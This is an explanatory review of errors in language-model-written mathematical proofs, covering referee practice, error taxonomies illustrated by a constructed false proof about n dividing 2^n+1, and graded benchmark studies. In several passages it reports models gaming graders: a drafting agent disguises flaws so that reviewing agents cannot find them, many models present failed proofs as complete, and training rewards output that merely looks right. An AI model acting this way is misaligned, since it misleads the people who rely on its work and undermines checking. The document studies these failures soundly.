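# Errors in mathematical proofs written by language models, and the work of reviewing them

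## What a referee relies on, and how language models write proofs

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement follows from things mathematicians already accept. For most of history only people wrote proofs, though from the 1970s computers helped with some by working through huge numbers of cases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too, for problems ranging from school olympiad questions to ones that had been open for decades. Many of these proofs are right, but some are wrong. Checking them is usually the job of a referee (or reviewer), an expert who judges whether a proof is correct and acceptable, mostly for a journal and mostly unpaid. How much harder machine-written proofs make that job depends on how referees read proofs and how the models write them.

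### Informal proofs and the steps they leave out

Nearly every proof in a mathematics journal is an informal proof, an argument in ordinary mathematical language for a human reader. A formal proof spells out every inference in a computer language such as Lean, so that a program can check each step. A version of a proof that Lean has verified in this way is a Lean certificate.

Informal proofs skip steps. In the old argument that no fraction p/q squares to 2, the author supposes that p² = 2q² and writes "so p is even". The equation shows only that p² is even. Concluding that p is even also requires the fact that the square of an odd number is odd, which hardly any author would write down. To supply this step, a reader has to know what even and odd numbers are, not just follow the grammar of the sentence. Larvor (2011), in *How to think about informal proofs*, describes informal proofs in general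 as arguments that depend on their content as well as their logical form.

In research papers the omissions are much larger. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, found from interviews that mathematicians often leave gaps intentionally. A gap is a place where the written argument does not establish what the next step needs, whether or not the claim is true. The fullest evidence on the practice comes from *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), a sociologist's study based on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and about 100 technical referee reports. A proof with every detail would be too long for anyone to take in, and one referee in the study complained that a paper explained too much.

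What counts as routine varies with the reader, though. Greiffenhagen repeats an old joke that a step Bochner calls obvious takes you half an hour to work out, while one von Neumann calls obvious takes three months if you are a genius. Omitted steps are also a natural place for errors. Authors usually omit a step because they see no problem there, rarely to hide a doubt, and a mistake that survived the author's own checking is probably somewhere the author saw no problem. Nathanson (2008), in *Desperately seeking mathematical truth*, says more harshly that much of what mathematicians publish consists of sketches, hints and intuitions that were obvious to the author at the time of writing.

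### Why referees do not recheck every line

Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that refereeing a mathematics paper takes eight to ten hours on average, compared with two to six in other disciplines. Several had spent far longer. One called 50 hours "not unusual", and another had once done nothing else for about six weeks. Because refereeing takes so much work, most journals ask only one person to check correctness.

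Referees seldom check a proof line by line. Editors said that ideally every line would be checked, but that in practice they settle for a referee who is fairly confident the result is right. In a survey of 13 editors that Greiffenhagen cites, only half expected referees to check all the details. Checking selectively saves time, but it is also partly a deliberate method. One interviewee argued that a line-by-line reader loses sight of the overall argument, and that it is better to identify the main steps, separate those that known techniques would obviously handle from those the reader has no idea how to do, and spend the time on the latter. Another described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because anyone who had thought about the problem knew the difficulty had to be there. *Accepted proofs* (2023) similarly describes referees who, when they have seen a type of argument before, look mainly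 at the details that their experience suggests are likely to cause problems.

The weakness is plain enough. One of the interviewees had read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part. An error in a plausible stretch of text can survive this kind of reading, and does. Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, had earlier listened to Wiles lecture on the argument and noticed nothing wrong. Only during the refereeing, when Katz was emailing Wiles about each step he could not follow, did one of the questions turn out to have no answer. (The flaw was fundamental.)

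The problem in that episode also surfaced in a typical way. Referees rarely catch a mistake that invalidates a result. Far more often they get stuck and ask the author to fill in the step, which the author usually can. Errors they miss tend to be found later, when someone tries to use the theorem. All this is testimony, and Greiffenhagen's sample leans towards editors of higher-ranking journals, so it is poor evidence of how many errors mathematicians miss, though good evidence of how they read.

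### The cues that guide the reading

A referee who doesn't check everything needs a way to decide what to skip. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) use "smell", a term from software engineering, for the impression experienced readers form of how convincing a proof is, well before they have checked its steps. They add that readers now rely on smell more heavily because papers in some fields routinely run past a hundred pages.

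A referee's impression of a paper depends partly on who wrote it. Most mathematics journals tell the referee who the author is, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees admitted that they check less when the author has a long record of papers that held up. They trust such an author less in a new area, and new PhDs have not yet earned this trust. Some authors have a reputation for sloppiness, which experts sometimes mention when an editor asks for their first opinion of a paper. One editor said the process would break down if every paper got the scrutiny that a newcomer's gets, though the practice may look like favouritism. Authors also have a reason to avoid serious mistakes, which can damage their standing.

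Referees also rely on the writing. Someone who uses a field's terms correctly and applies its techniques in the usual way has normally spent years in it. Klowden and Tao observe that proofs by authors without good intuition usually have enough superficial problems to arouse suspicion before anyone looks for the logical flaw. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) lists similar signals, including the quality of the exposition, the treatment of edge cases, and whether the claims seem plausible given what is already known.

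Every research paper relies on theorems proved elsewhere. Mathematicians refer to results in the literature without checking their proofs in detail, as Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove point out, so an accurate citation takes the place of an argument that neither the author nor the referee will reread. A referee who recognises the theorem and sees that the author has stated its conditions correctly also learns that the author knows the subject.

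Finally, authors give more space to what they found hard. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls the traces of this "natural friction": an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma (a smaller statement on the way to the main theorem), a change of notation, or a paragraph the author has obviously rewritten several times. Readers can use these to tell where to slow down. Referees also treat a drop in detail as a warning. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees described noticing that a paper had suddenly become less detailed and a little slack, and said that every word needed checking from that point on.

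These things are useful because a human author can hardly produce them without understanding the mathematics, although none of them makes a proof correct. Several mathematicians argue that they do not indicate understanding in machine-written text.

### How a language model produces a proof

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a language model as a function from finite sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) to probability distributions over the vocabulary, so the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A proof of a few pages takes several thousand such picks. This process doesn't check any line against the rules of logic, so whether a step is valid depends on how well training has set the model's internal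 numbers.

That training starts with an enormous body of text, including mathematical papers, which the model learns to predict. The model learns the style of these papers as well as their mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) remarks that language models learnt "proof by citation" and "proof by authority" all too well. Liu notes that papers also contain errors, and that they record the finished argument without the failed attempts.

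Developers then train the model on problems. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of the kind of text that scored well. The simplest grader compares a final answer with the known one. This is easy and reliable, but it can reward a bad argument that ends in the correct answer. On the Lean community (2025) forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard relayed Daniel Litt's point that guessing an answer is sometimes much easier than proving the guess right. To reward whole proofs, a developer needs a grader that can judge them, which may be a person, a formal checker such as Lean, or another language model. The model learns to write what that grader accepts, so if the grader misses certain kinds of error, training can make the model more likely to produce them.

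Nobody outside the leading companies knows in much detail how they handle this with their strongest models. Good graders for advanced work are scarce. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, says that most open datasets contain few research-level tasks with a reliable correctness check. Tao thinks the problem is general, and that generative AI is geared more toward making output look satisfactory than toward the property that this appearance is supposed to indicate.

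Most serious attempts at research problems now also use a harness, which is software that makes the model draft, check and revise over many calls. Rethlas, an open-source harness that Liu describes, has two parts. The first writes a candidate proof as a chain of lemmas ending in the theorem. The second referees the proof and returns a list of errors and gaps, and the two repeat this until the list is empty. The second part starts each check from a blank context and sees only the proof and its references, not how the first part arrived at them, because models tend to accept their own proofs much as human authors do. On one problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone wrote a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas wrote a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu works on these systems and chose the example, so it shows that the method can help but is little evidence of how often it does.

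*AI co-mathematician* (2026), which presents another system of this type, reports a problem with the method. When the drafting agent cannot fix a flaw, it sometimes tries to satisfy the reviewing agents with an argument that is still flawed but in which they can no longer find the error. People also have trouble untangling these arguments.

### From olympiad medals to open problems

In April 2025 Buzzard called the models' answers to the December 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, "abysmal". That July, as Liu recounts, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, which is gold-medal level, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification. By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro was solving minor open problems left by Paul Erdős, and in February the First Proof project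 began testing models on unpublished lemmas from mathematicians' own research. Early in 2026 Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a fully autonomous AI. On May 20 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which Quanta Magazine called the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude, followed in July, and in August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean certificates. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day. A failure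 rate from 2025, or even from the spring of 2026, therefore describes models that their makers have since replaced and is no guide to how often current ones fail.

### Three ways to measure the burden

The reviewer's burden is the expert time needed to reach a sound verdict on a proof, and the risk of reaching a wrong one. People who say that AI proofs burden referees may mean any of three quantities, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

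Expert time per page is the most direct measure of the work of reviewing a proof. Counting by the page matters because proofs differ so much in length, and a long one takes longer to review whether a person or a language model wrote it.

The chance of missing an error is the probability that a referee passes a flawed proof. Referees can work faster by skipping more, but this raises that chance. So if they spent the same time on machine proofs as on human ones, we would still need to know how many errors they missed in each to tell whether the two were equally easy to judge.

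The total refereeing load is the number of proofs multiplied by the time each one takes to check, so it can grow even if no proof becomes harder to read. It was already growing before language models wrote proofs. Top journals collect "quick opinions" on a paper's importance before anyone checks its proofs, and Greiffenhagen (2023), in a companion study, attributes this practice partly to rising submissions. Tao expects AI to make proofs, now scarce, so abundant that volunteer referees cannot keep up.

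*The Shape of Math To Come* describes a hypothetical system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. A reader who cannot tell which one is wrong has to check them all. At eight to ten hours a paper, each day's output would take 800 to 1,000 hours of expert reading. The papers could be somewhat easier to referee, page for page, than human ones and still overwhelm the journals. Counting submissions therefore cannot settle whether a machine proof is harder to referee than a human proof of similar length. That depends on the time each page takes and the chance of missing an error.

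## The recurring kinds of error, shown in one false proof

People who grade machine-written proofs often find the same few kinds of error, and four of them matter most to a referee. An unjustified step is a claim the proof needs but calls clear or standard instead of arguing for it. An invented lemma is a cited result that doesn't exist or is weaker than the version the proof relies on. Overclaimed generality is a stated conclusion wider than what the argument proves. A case omission is a case the proof should cover but doesn't mention. Each kind calls for a different kind of reading, and one mistake can take all four forms.

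### A false claim with a mostly sound proof

The following example is a constructed one, and no language model wrote it. The claim is that if a positive whole number n divides 2^n + 1 without remainder, then n is a power of 3. The first cases fit: 3 divides 2^3 + 1 = 9, and 9 divides 2^9 + 1 = 513. (The number 1 fits too, as 3^0.)

The proof first shows, correctly, that for n above 1 the smallest prime factor p of n is 3. Since 2^n + 1 is odd, n and p are odd. Dividing 2^n by p leaves remainder −1, so dividing its square, 2^(2n), leaves remainder 1. Let d be the order of 2 modulo p, the smallest positive exponent for which 2^d leaves remainder 1 on division by p. The order divides every exponent with that property, so d divides 2n. By Fermat's little theorem, 2^(p−1) also leaves remainder 1, so d divides p − 1.

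Suppose d had an odd prime factor. That prime would divide n and be smaller than p, which is impossible because p is the smallest prime factor of n. So d is a power of 2. It cannot be a multiple of 4, because it divides 2n and n is odd. Therefore d divides 2, which means p divides 2^2 − 1 = 3, and p is 3.

Then comes the bad step: "The same argument applies to every other prime factor of n, so n is a power of 3."

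The argument doesn't apply to a larger prime factor q, because it ruled out odd factors of d by using the fact that p was the smallest prime factor of n. Since 3 divides n, the order of 2 modulo q may be divisible by 3, as it is for q = 19, where the order is 18. The number n = 9 × 19 = 171 is a counterexample. Because 2^9 = 512 is one less than 27 × 19, it leaves remainder −1 on division by 19, and so does its 19th power, 2^171. Similarly, 2^3 = 8 leaves remainder −1 on division by 9, and so does its 57th power, which is also 2^171. Both 9 and 19 therefore divide 2^171 + 1, so 171 does too, but 171 is not a power of 3.

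Testing small cases doesn't expose the error. The only numbers below 171 with the property are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, so a reader who tried everything up to 150 would come away more confident. The first counterexample is this large because the order of 2 modulo n's next prime factor after 3 has to be twice a power of 3. No prime has order 6, only 19 has order 18, and 18 divides 2n only if 9 divides n.

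### Four ways to write the bad step

As an unjustified step, the sentence might read: "The remaining prime factors of n are easily seen to equal 3 as well." It gives no argument, so the reader has to supply one by rerunning the proof with q in place of p and noticing where the proof relied on p being the smallest prime factor. The reader must first decide that the step is worth checking, even though sound papers are full of sentences like it.

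Phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument" can signal an unsupported claim in a proof, but some unsupported claims appear without them. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, searched eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash for such phrases, then had a language model judge whether the proof relied on each flagged sentence without supporting it. They had already found at least one unsupported claim in every proof by reading, but the search caught one in only four. In the other four, Gemini had applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions did not hold, with no telltale wording. Eight proofs by a weak model can't show how common such errors are, but they do show that a reviewer who checks only sentences with these phrases can miss them.

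With an invented lemma, the step reads, "By a standard lemma, if n divides a^n + 1, then every prime factor of n divides a + 1." Setting a = 2 makes every prime factor of n a divisor of 3. The lemma would be true if it said "the smallest prime factor" instead of "every prime factor", so a reader checking the literature has to find the real statement and compare it word by word. Failing to find the lemma is only weak evidence against it, since true lemmas can be hard to find too. Testing the lemma on small numbers is quicker. With a = 3 and n = 10, the number 3^10 + 1 = 59,050 is a multiple of 10, but 5 is a prime factor of 10 and does not divide a + 1 = 4. This counterexample is much smaller than any for the particular claim that the lemma supports.

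Some invented citations are cruder. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 machine-written proofs, mostly of competition problems, graded by people. In over 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem, G8 from the 2004 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), often for questions that had nothing to do with geometry, such as one about contestants moving up a restaurant queue. The citation consistently appeared where the model seemed to be stuck. Near misses are harder to spot. One bibliography in Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's sample gave an author the wrong initials, and their automatic check missed the error because the surname matched.

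A formal proof gives much better protection here than an informal one, which has no compiler to check its references. *MA-ProofBench* (2026), a test of theorem proving in mathematical analysis, reports that when a model refers to a theorem missing from Lean's library, the compiler stops with an "unknown identifier" error.

When a proof overclaims generality, the bad sentence can be left out entirely. The proof ends with "Hence p = 3, which proves the theorem." Everything up to the last clause is true, so a reader who checks only whether each line follows from the one before may see nothing wrong until the end, and may be reading less carefully by then. Readers can catch the error by comparing the last thing proved, which concerns only the smallest prime factor, with the theorem, which concerns all of them.

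A more obvious version of this error generalises from examples, such as checking 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 and concluding that the claim always holds. Dekoninck and colleagues reproduce such a proof by Grok 3 Mini, for a geometry problem about all acute-angled triangles. The model worked through the equilateral triangle, tried a triangle with particular coordinates, and attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding errors. It then claimed that the result held for all acute-angled triangles.

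The case omission needs a longer passage: "Let q be any other prime factor of n, and let e be the order of 2 modulo q. If e is 1 or 2, then q divides 3. If e is a multiple of 4, then 4 divides 2n, which is impossible because n is odd. So q = 3." Both cases are handled correctly, but the list omits every order that has an odd prime factor and is not a multiple of 4, such as 18. To find the gap, the reader has to work out the possible values of e independently and compare them with the list. This is arguably the most persuasive of the four versions, because the reasoning given for each listed case is correct.

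### Circular arguments, misread problems and minor slips

A circular argument uses its conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. The error is harder to see when the premise and conclusion are worded differently. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, a test built from undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. A model had to show that a relation was a partial order, which requires antisymmetry, meaning that two different elements can't each come before the other. The model derived antisymmetry from the absence of cycles, which in that setting was the same fact restated.

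A model that misreads a problem may correctly answer a different question. In another of Kong and colleagues' examples, the condition |x| > M, which covers large negative numbers as well as large positive ones, became x > M. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this error "silent reformulation" and describe a research problem in which the model replaced the specified polynomials with better-known related ones. A reader can catch the error by rereading the question after finishing the proof.

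An error's severity is separate from its kind. A fatal error stops the proof from establishing its conclusion and has no local repair. A recoverable error is local, and a competent reader can fix it without changing the argument. If the proof above had called n odd without explaining why, the error would be recoverable, since one clause supplies the reason. The sentence about the other prime factors is fatal to the proof that n is a power of 3. If the proof only had to show that 3 divides every such n above 1, deleting that sentence would fix it.

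An error can also be fatal when the theorem is true. Kong and colleagues print a machine-written proof that the circle is the shortest closed curve enclosing a given area. The proof shows that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle, but it doesn't show that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because the square of the largest number couldn't be larger than the number itself, and 1 is the only positive whole number for which that holds. The experts marked this error as fatal and an earlier one, about which side of the curve a perpendicular vector pointed to, as recoverable. So a referee can infer little about whether a proof works from knowing that its theorem is true.

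### Where the published lists of errors differ

Several other groups have drawn up their own lists. Two early ones came from olympiad problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) sorted errors on the 2025 USA olympiad into four broad classes: logic, assumption, creativity and arithmetic. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) used six fallacies for problems from the IMO shortlist. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) listed ten failure modes on school and undergraduate problems. *ComBench* (2026) has a list for olympiad combinatorics. The most recent list is in *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which used Lean to label the steps of informal proofs as training data for an AI checker.

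The table matches each of the four kinds of error to the nearest heading in each list. The entries for Dekoninck and colleagues are the categories they gave an AI assistant that flagged possible problems for the human judges.

| List | Unjustified step | Invented lemma | Overclaimed generality | Case omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrov and colleagues | logic | assumption | no heading | no heading |
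| Mahdavi and colleagues | proposal without verification | inventing wrong facts | proof by example | no heading |
| Guo and colleagues | vague argument | no heading | over generalization | wrong division; boundary neglect |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | oversimplification | citing non-standard works or theorems | overgeneralization | missing edge cases |
| Banerjee and Bhattacharjee | premise smuggling | citation fabrication | local-to-global gap | no heading |
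| *ComBench* | unjustified leap | false lemma | proof closure gap | incomplete case analysis |
| Kong and colleagues | unjustified logical leap | mathematical fact error; theorem misapplication | incomplete argument | incomplete argument |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | unjustified assumption | theorem misapplication | no heading | missing case or side condition |

All eight lists have a category for unjustified steps. They agree much less about invented lemmas, because some classify errors by whether a claim is true and others by its supposed source. *ComBench* puts false claims and unsupported theorem-like assertions under one heading. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee separate such errors by whether there is a citation to look up. Kong and colleagues use "citation error" only for a proof that refers to the wrong one of its own steps.

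Papers classify the use of a real theorem outside its conditions even less consistently. Kong and colleagues treat it as an error of assumption, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee as a disguised form of premise smuggling. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues excluded such cases from their data, along with other failures they attributed to the translation into Lean. Lean had rejected the formal versions of the excluded steps, but when the researchers had another AI model judge 30 of the steps without seeing the labels, it found 26 correct and justified.

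A deeper disagreement is over whether a true but unjustified step counts as an error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark the first step that lacks support, whether or not it is true. They contrast this with ProcessBench, an earlier collection of annotated solutions, which counts missing support as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The human judges for the Open Proof Corpus were told that if a proof called a step trivial when it was not immediately obvious, they should assume the model could not derive it and fail the proof. This was fair as a test because the developers had told the models not to skip steps, but a journal referee would more likely ask the author to justify the step.

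Under the same rules, a proof also failed if it cited a theorem that a judge could not find immediately online, so a real result from a specialist paper could count against the proof just as an invented one would. Guo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade proofs, and found that it tended to be too strict where it disagreed with human graders. For example, it tended to call a proof incomplete when the proof correctly used an unfamiliar theorem. The human graders checked only whether each proof passed or failed, not which of the ten headings Gemini had chosen, so the headings are less certain than the verdicts.

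The lists also differ on how serious an omitted case is. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus accepted any proof that would earn at least five points out of seven, and they deducted about one point for omitting an edge case that is easy to settle. Kong and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if the experts had found neither a fatal nor a recoverable error. A proof with one small slip could therefore pass in the first study and fail in the second. The 2^n + 1 proof fails under both standards because the claim is false in the case it omits.

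Even within one list, a single flaw often fits two headings, because some headings describe how a passage reads, others how the conclusion relates to the argument, and others what the author misunderstood. One sentence can go wrong in all three ways. "The same argument applies to every other prime factor" asserts something without proof, extends a result about one prime to all of them, and skips the orders that contain a factor 3. On Kong and colleagues' list, it could be an unjustified leap, an incomplete argument or, because it is false, a mathematical fact error. Their example of a misread problem, in which the negative values of x are lost, is also a missing case.

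The same set of proofs could yield quite different percentages for "logic" or "missing cases" depending on how graders handle such overlaps. Petrov and colleagues recorded only the first failure in each solution. Mahdavi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues allowed several labels for one proof. Kong and colleagues had experts read past minor slips to the first fatal error, because machine-written proofs often contain a trivial mistake before the fatal one.

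## Graded competition and university-level proofs

In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, gave eleven language models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The best model earned 30% of the marks. GPT-5.5 earned 98% on the 2026 olympiad, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on MathArena, where some of the same researchers test new models on mathematics.

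Both numbers come from studies that gave models problems with known solutions and then marked the proofs, which is the simplest way to study errors. The table lists the main studies of this kind. People marked every proof in the first two, while in the others a language model did at least the first round of marking.

| Study | Problems | Models | Graders | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
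| Petrov and colleagues | 6, from the 2025 USAMO | 11, four attempts each | 4 people with olympiad experience | 2% to 30% of marks |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 1,010, mostly from school olympiads | 6 | 13 people with olympiad experience | 43% of proofs correct |
| Guo and colleagues | 200, from junior high school to undergraduate | 10, one attempt each | Gemini 2.5 Pro; people checked 240 of its verdicts | 14% to 59.5% of proofs correct |
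| Kong and colleagues | 245, undergraduate and doctoral-exam | 11, four attempts each | an AI checker trained on expert annotations | 20.5% to 64.5% correct (undergraduate); 2.2% to 48.9% (doctoral) |
| *Beyond Benchmarks* | 6, from the 2026 USAMO | GPT-5.5 and others | a panel of language models, then a manual review of every solution | 98% for GPT-5.5 |

### Six olympiad problems in 2025

The USAMO publishes no official solutions or marking schemes, so Petrov and colleagues wrote their own, using solutions from online forums that their graders had checked. Two graders then independently marked each proof out of seven points. Five of the models, including the top four, were added after the first round of grading, so the graders partly knew which models' proofs they were reading. That may have changed a few marks, but it could hardly account for the results. The top four models averaged between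 8 and 12.6 points out of 42, mostly from the two easiest problems. The other seven averaged two points or less, and only one of their 168 attempts earned full marks.

The first error in a solution was most often faulty logic, a category that included unjustified steps. o3-mini often called essential steps trivial. One solution by Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then asserted it for every index. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to invent sources when it could not solve a problem, and in all four of its attempts at the last problem it cited works that the graders could not find. Arithmetic errors were rarely the cause of failure, but every correct solution to the geometry problem was a long algebraic calculation with no geometric idea, so a reader had little choice but to check the algebra.

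Nearly every failed attempt read like a finished solution, but in two of them o3 conceded that it could not give a rigorous proof. Petrov and colleagues write that human contestants, by contrast, usually know whether they have solved a problem, but did not grade human scripts to test this.

### Five thousand proofs, and how well people judged them

The Open Proof Corpus is much larger. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs in four weeks, and the judges passed 43% of them. That percentage is a poor measure of the models' ability, because the researchers chose competitions they expected models to get about half right and added harder ones when the models did well. Among the school olympiads, the best model's success rate ranged from 92% on the Irish olympiad to 18% on the IMO shortlist.

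Some of the errors were small and easy to miss. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 had to show that a quantity was at least 2. It correctly showed that the quantity was at least 3 − S/3, where S was another sum, and that S was at least 3. It then concluded that the quantity was at least 2, as required, but this doesn't follow. A larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so S being at least 3 shows only that this lower bound is at most 2. In a geometry proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the base of an isosceles triangle but then set the wrong pair of angles equal.

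The models' prompt stated that admitting uncertainty was much better than making a false claim. But only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

The corpus also gives a rare estimate of how often people miss errors in machine-written proofs. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and few because the rules were unclear. If all of them had arisen from overlooked errors, a similar calculation implies that each judge passed roughly 9% of the wrong proofs. The true rate could be higher, since the judges also agreed when both missed the same error. Unlike journal referees, they saw an official solution where one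 existed and, after the first several hundred proofs, a list of possible problems written by o4-mini.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

Final answers are much easier to check than proofs, but the 2025 olympiad results suggested that a right answer does not usually come with a right proof. Some of the models that did poorly on the USAMO, which requires proofs, had rivalled top contestants in competitions that require only a numerical answer. The USAMO's problems are also harder, which may explain part of the gap.

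Dekoninck and colleagues compared final-answer accuracy with proof correctness on 112 problems from final-answer competitions. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer and had judges read the arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had reached the right answer about equally often. When the proof also had to be correct, Gemini's score fell by only 8%, but o3's fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. The size of the drop therefore varies a lot between models, and a model's final-answer score is a poor guide to it. Flawed proofs of correct answers were more common on harder problems and in geometry.

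On one USAMO problem, the model QwQ correctly found that every even number satisfied the condition, but then boxed "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

Guo and colleagues chose 200 problems that ask for a proof, so models could not score by guessing an answer. Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly 60% right, and the other eight models got between 14% and 37%. Eight of the ten models failed more than 40% of even the easiest problems. Most failures involved steps that broke a rule of logic or algebra, assumptions the proof had not established, vague arguments, or incomplete proofs. This mix hardly changed with the difficulty of the problem. When the researchers told three of the models to look for such errors before answering, no model's overall score rose by more than 4.5 percentage points.

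### Higher scores and harder problems in 2026

*MathArena* (2025), an earlier paper on the same platform, reports that the models it tested scored below 40% on the 2025 IMO, where unreleased systems reached gold-medal level. Within a year, GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, scored 98% on the USAMO. It lost less than one mark out of 42 on average, which leaves almost no errors to study.

MathArena also entered models in two undergraduate competitions, where the official juries marked the solutions. The Putnam organisers accepted six sets of solutions, knowing that language models had written them. The jury of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer competition marked one set without being told that a model had written it. Blind marking is stronger evidence because a grader who knows that a machine wrote a proof may read it more suspiciously or more generously. Each of these contests has only six to twelve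 problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* treats the results as a sign of general progress and warns against using them to rank models.

Kong and colleagues found lower top scores on university mathematics. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of those at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. These results are not directly comparable with the olympiad scores, because Kong and colleagues left out of their test the problems that models consistently solved.

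GPT-5.5 may have done noticeably better on the undergraduate problems than its score suggests, because the AI checker sometimes rejects valid proofs. On 94 proofs that experts had judged, the checker accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 85% of the invalid ones. If 77 of every 100 proofs were valid, a checker with those error rates would accept about 61 of the 77 and wrongly accept three or four of the other 23, for a reported score of about 64.5%. The real difference is probably smaller, though, because the 94 proofs came from a collection that the researchers had deliberately stocked with plausible proofs on which repeated AI checks disagreed. The checker may well do better on ordinary proofs.

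### Which errors became rare

Kong and colleagues classified the failed proofs of GPT-5.5 and a weaker open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on the same problems, giving each proof one label.

| Kind of error | Intern-S2-Preview-35B | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong aim, such as trying to refute a true statement | 36 | 27 |
| Misread problem | 12 | 14 |
| Unjustified assumption | 16 | 10 |
| Misapplied theorem | 1 | 2 |
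| Unjustified logical leap | 41 | 13 |
| Circular argument | 11 | 4 |
| False mathematical claim | 18 | 8 |
| Calculation error | 11 | 1 |
| Incomplete argument | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 8 | 1 |
| Other | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 177 | 94 |

Calculation errors, incomplete arguments and wrong references almost disappeared in the stronger model, and logical leaps fell by about two thirds, but misreadings did not fall. Misreadings and wrong aims together account for 41 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures. Leaps and unsupported assumptions still account for another 23. In one example of a wrong aim, a model declared a true statement false and tried to build a counterexample, although the statement follows from the implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus.

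With fewer slips, a referee has less tedious correcting to do but also fewer superficial problems to prompt suspicion, and a proof without slips can still rest on an unsupported assumption. The comparison is between two models tested at the same time, so it shows how errors change with ability more directly than how they changed between 2025 and 2026.

Models also offer proofs of false statements. MathArena tests for this with 87 false claims based on recent research papers, and *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models still do this frequently. A language model judges the answers in that test, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

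It is harder to tell what happened to invented lemmas, which were conspicuous in 2025. Kong and colleagues have no separate category for nonexistent sources, so an invented result could be counted as a false claim or an unjustified assumption. Their prompt also told the models that using any result from beyond early undergraduate courses would earn a zero. A model that followed this instruction had little reason to cite the literature, but research proofs have to cite it. A low count of invented lemmas here would therefore be weak evidence that referees can stop looking up references.

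### How the counts depend on the grading

Tallies that count only the first failure in a proof, as in the olympiad study, or only the first fatal error leave out the proof's other errors. If a model misreads the problem in its opening line and later omits a case, the tally counts only the misreading. Early errors are therefore overrepresented, while omitted cases and overclaimed conclusions, which often come near the end, can go uncounted. This doesn't affect the total number of failed proofs, but it makes the percentages for each kind of error less reliable.

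Grading rules also affect how many proofs are counted as wrong. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus failed any proof that left out heavy algebra, even if it described the method. A journal referee might prefer the shorter version. Some of the proofs counted as wrong may therefore contain no false steps and have failed only because they gave less detail than the prompt required.

The choice of grader can matter even more when the grader is a language model. Guo and colleagues had three models mark the same proofs. The success rate of one version of DeepSeek-R1 was 37% according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56.5% according to DeepSeek-R1 itself, and 65.5% according to Doubao 1.6. The three largely agreed on which models were better, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. Gemini's verdicts matched those of the human graders closely in the sample they checked, which is a reason to prefer its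 lower figures. The older models in the olympiad study were far too lenient as graders. Human graders gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave the same solutions 19.5, even though it had the marking scheme and a correct solution.

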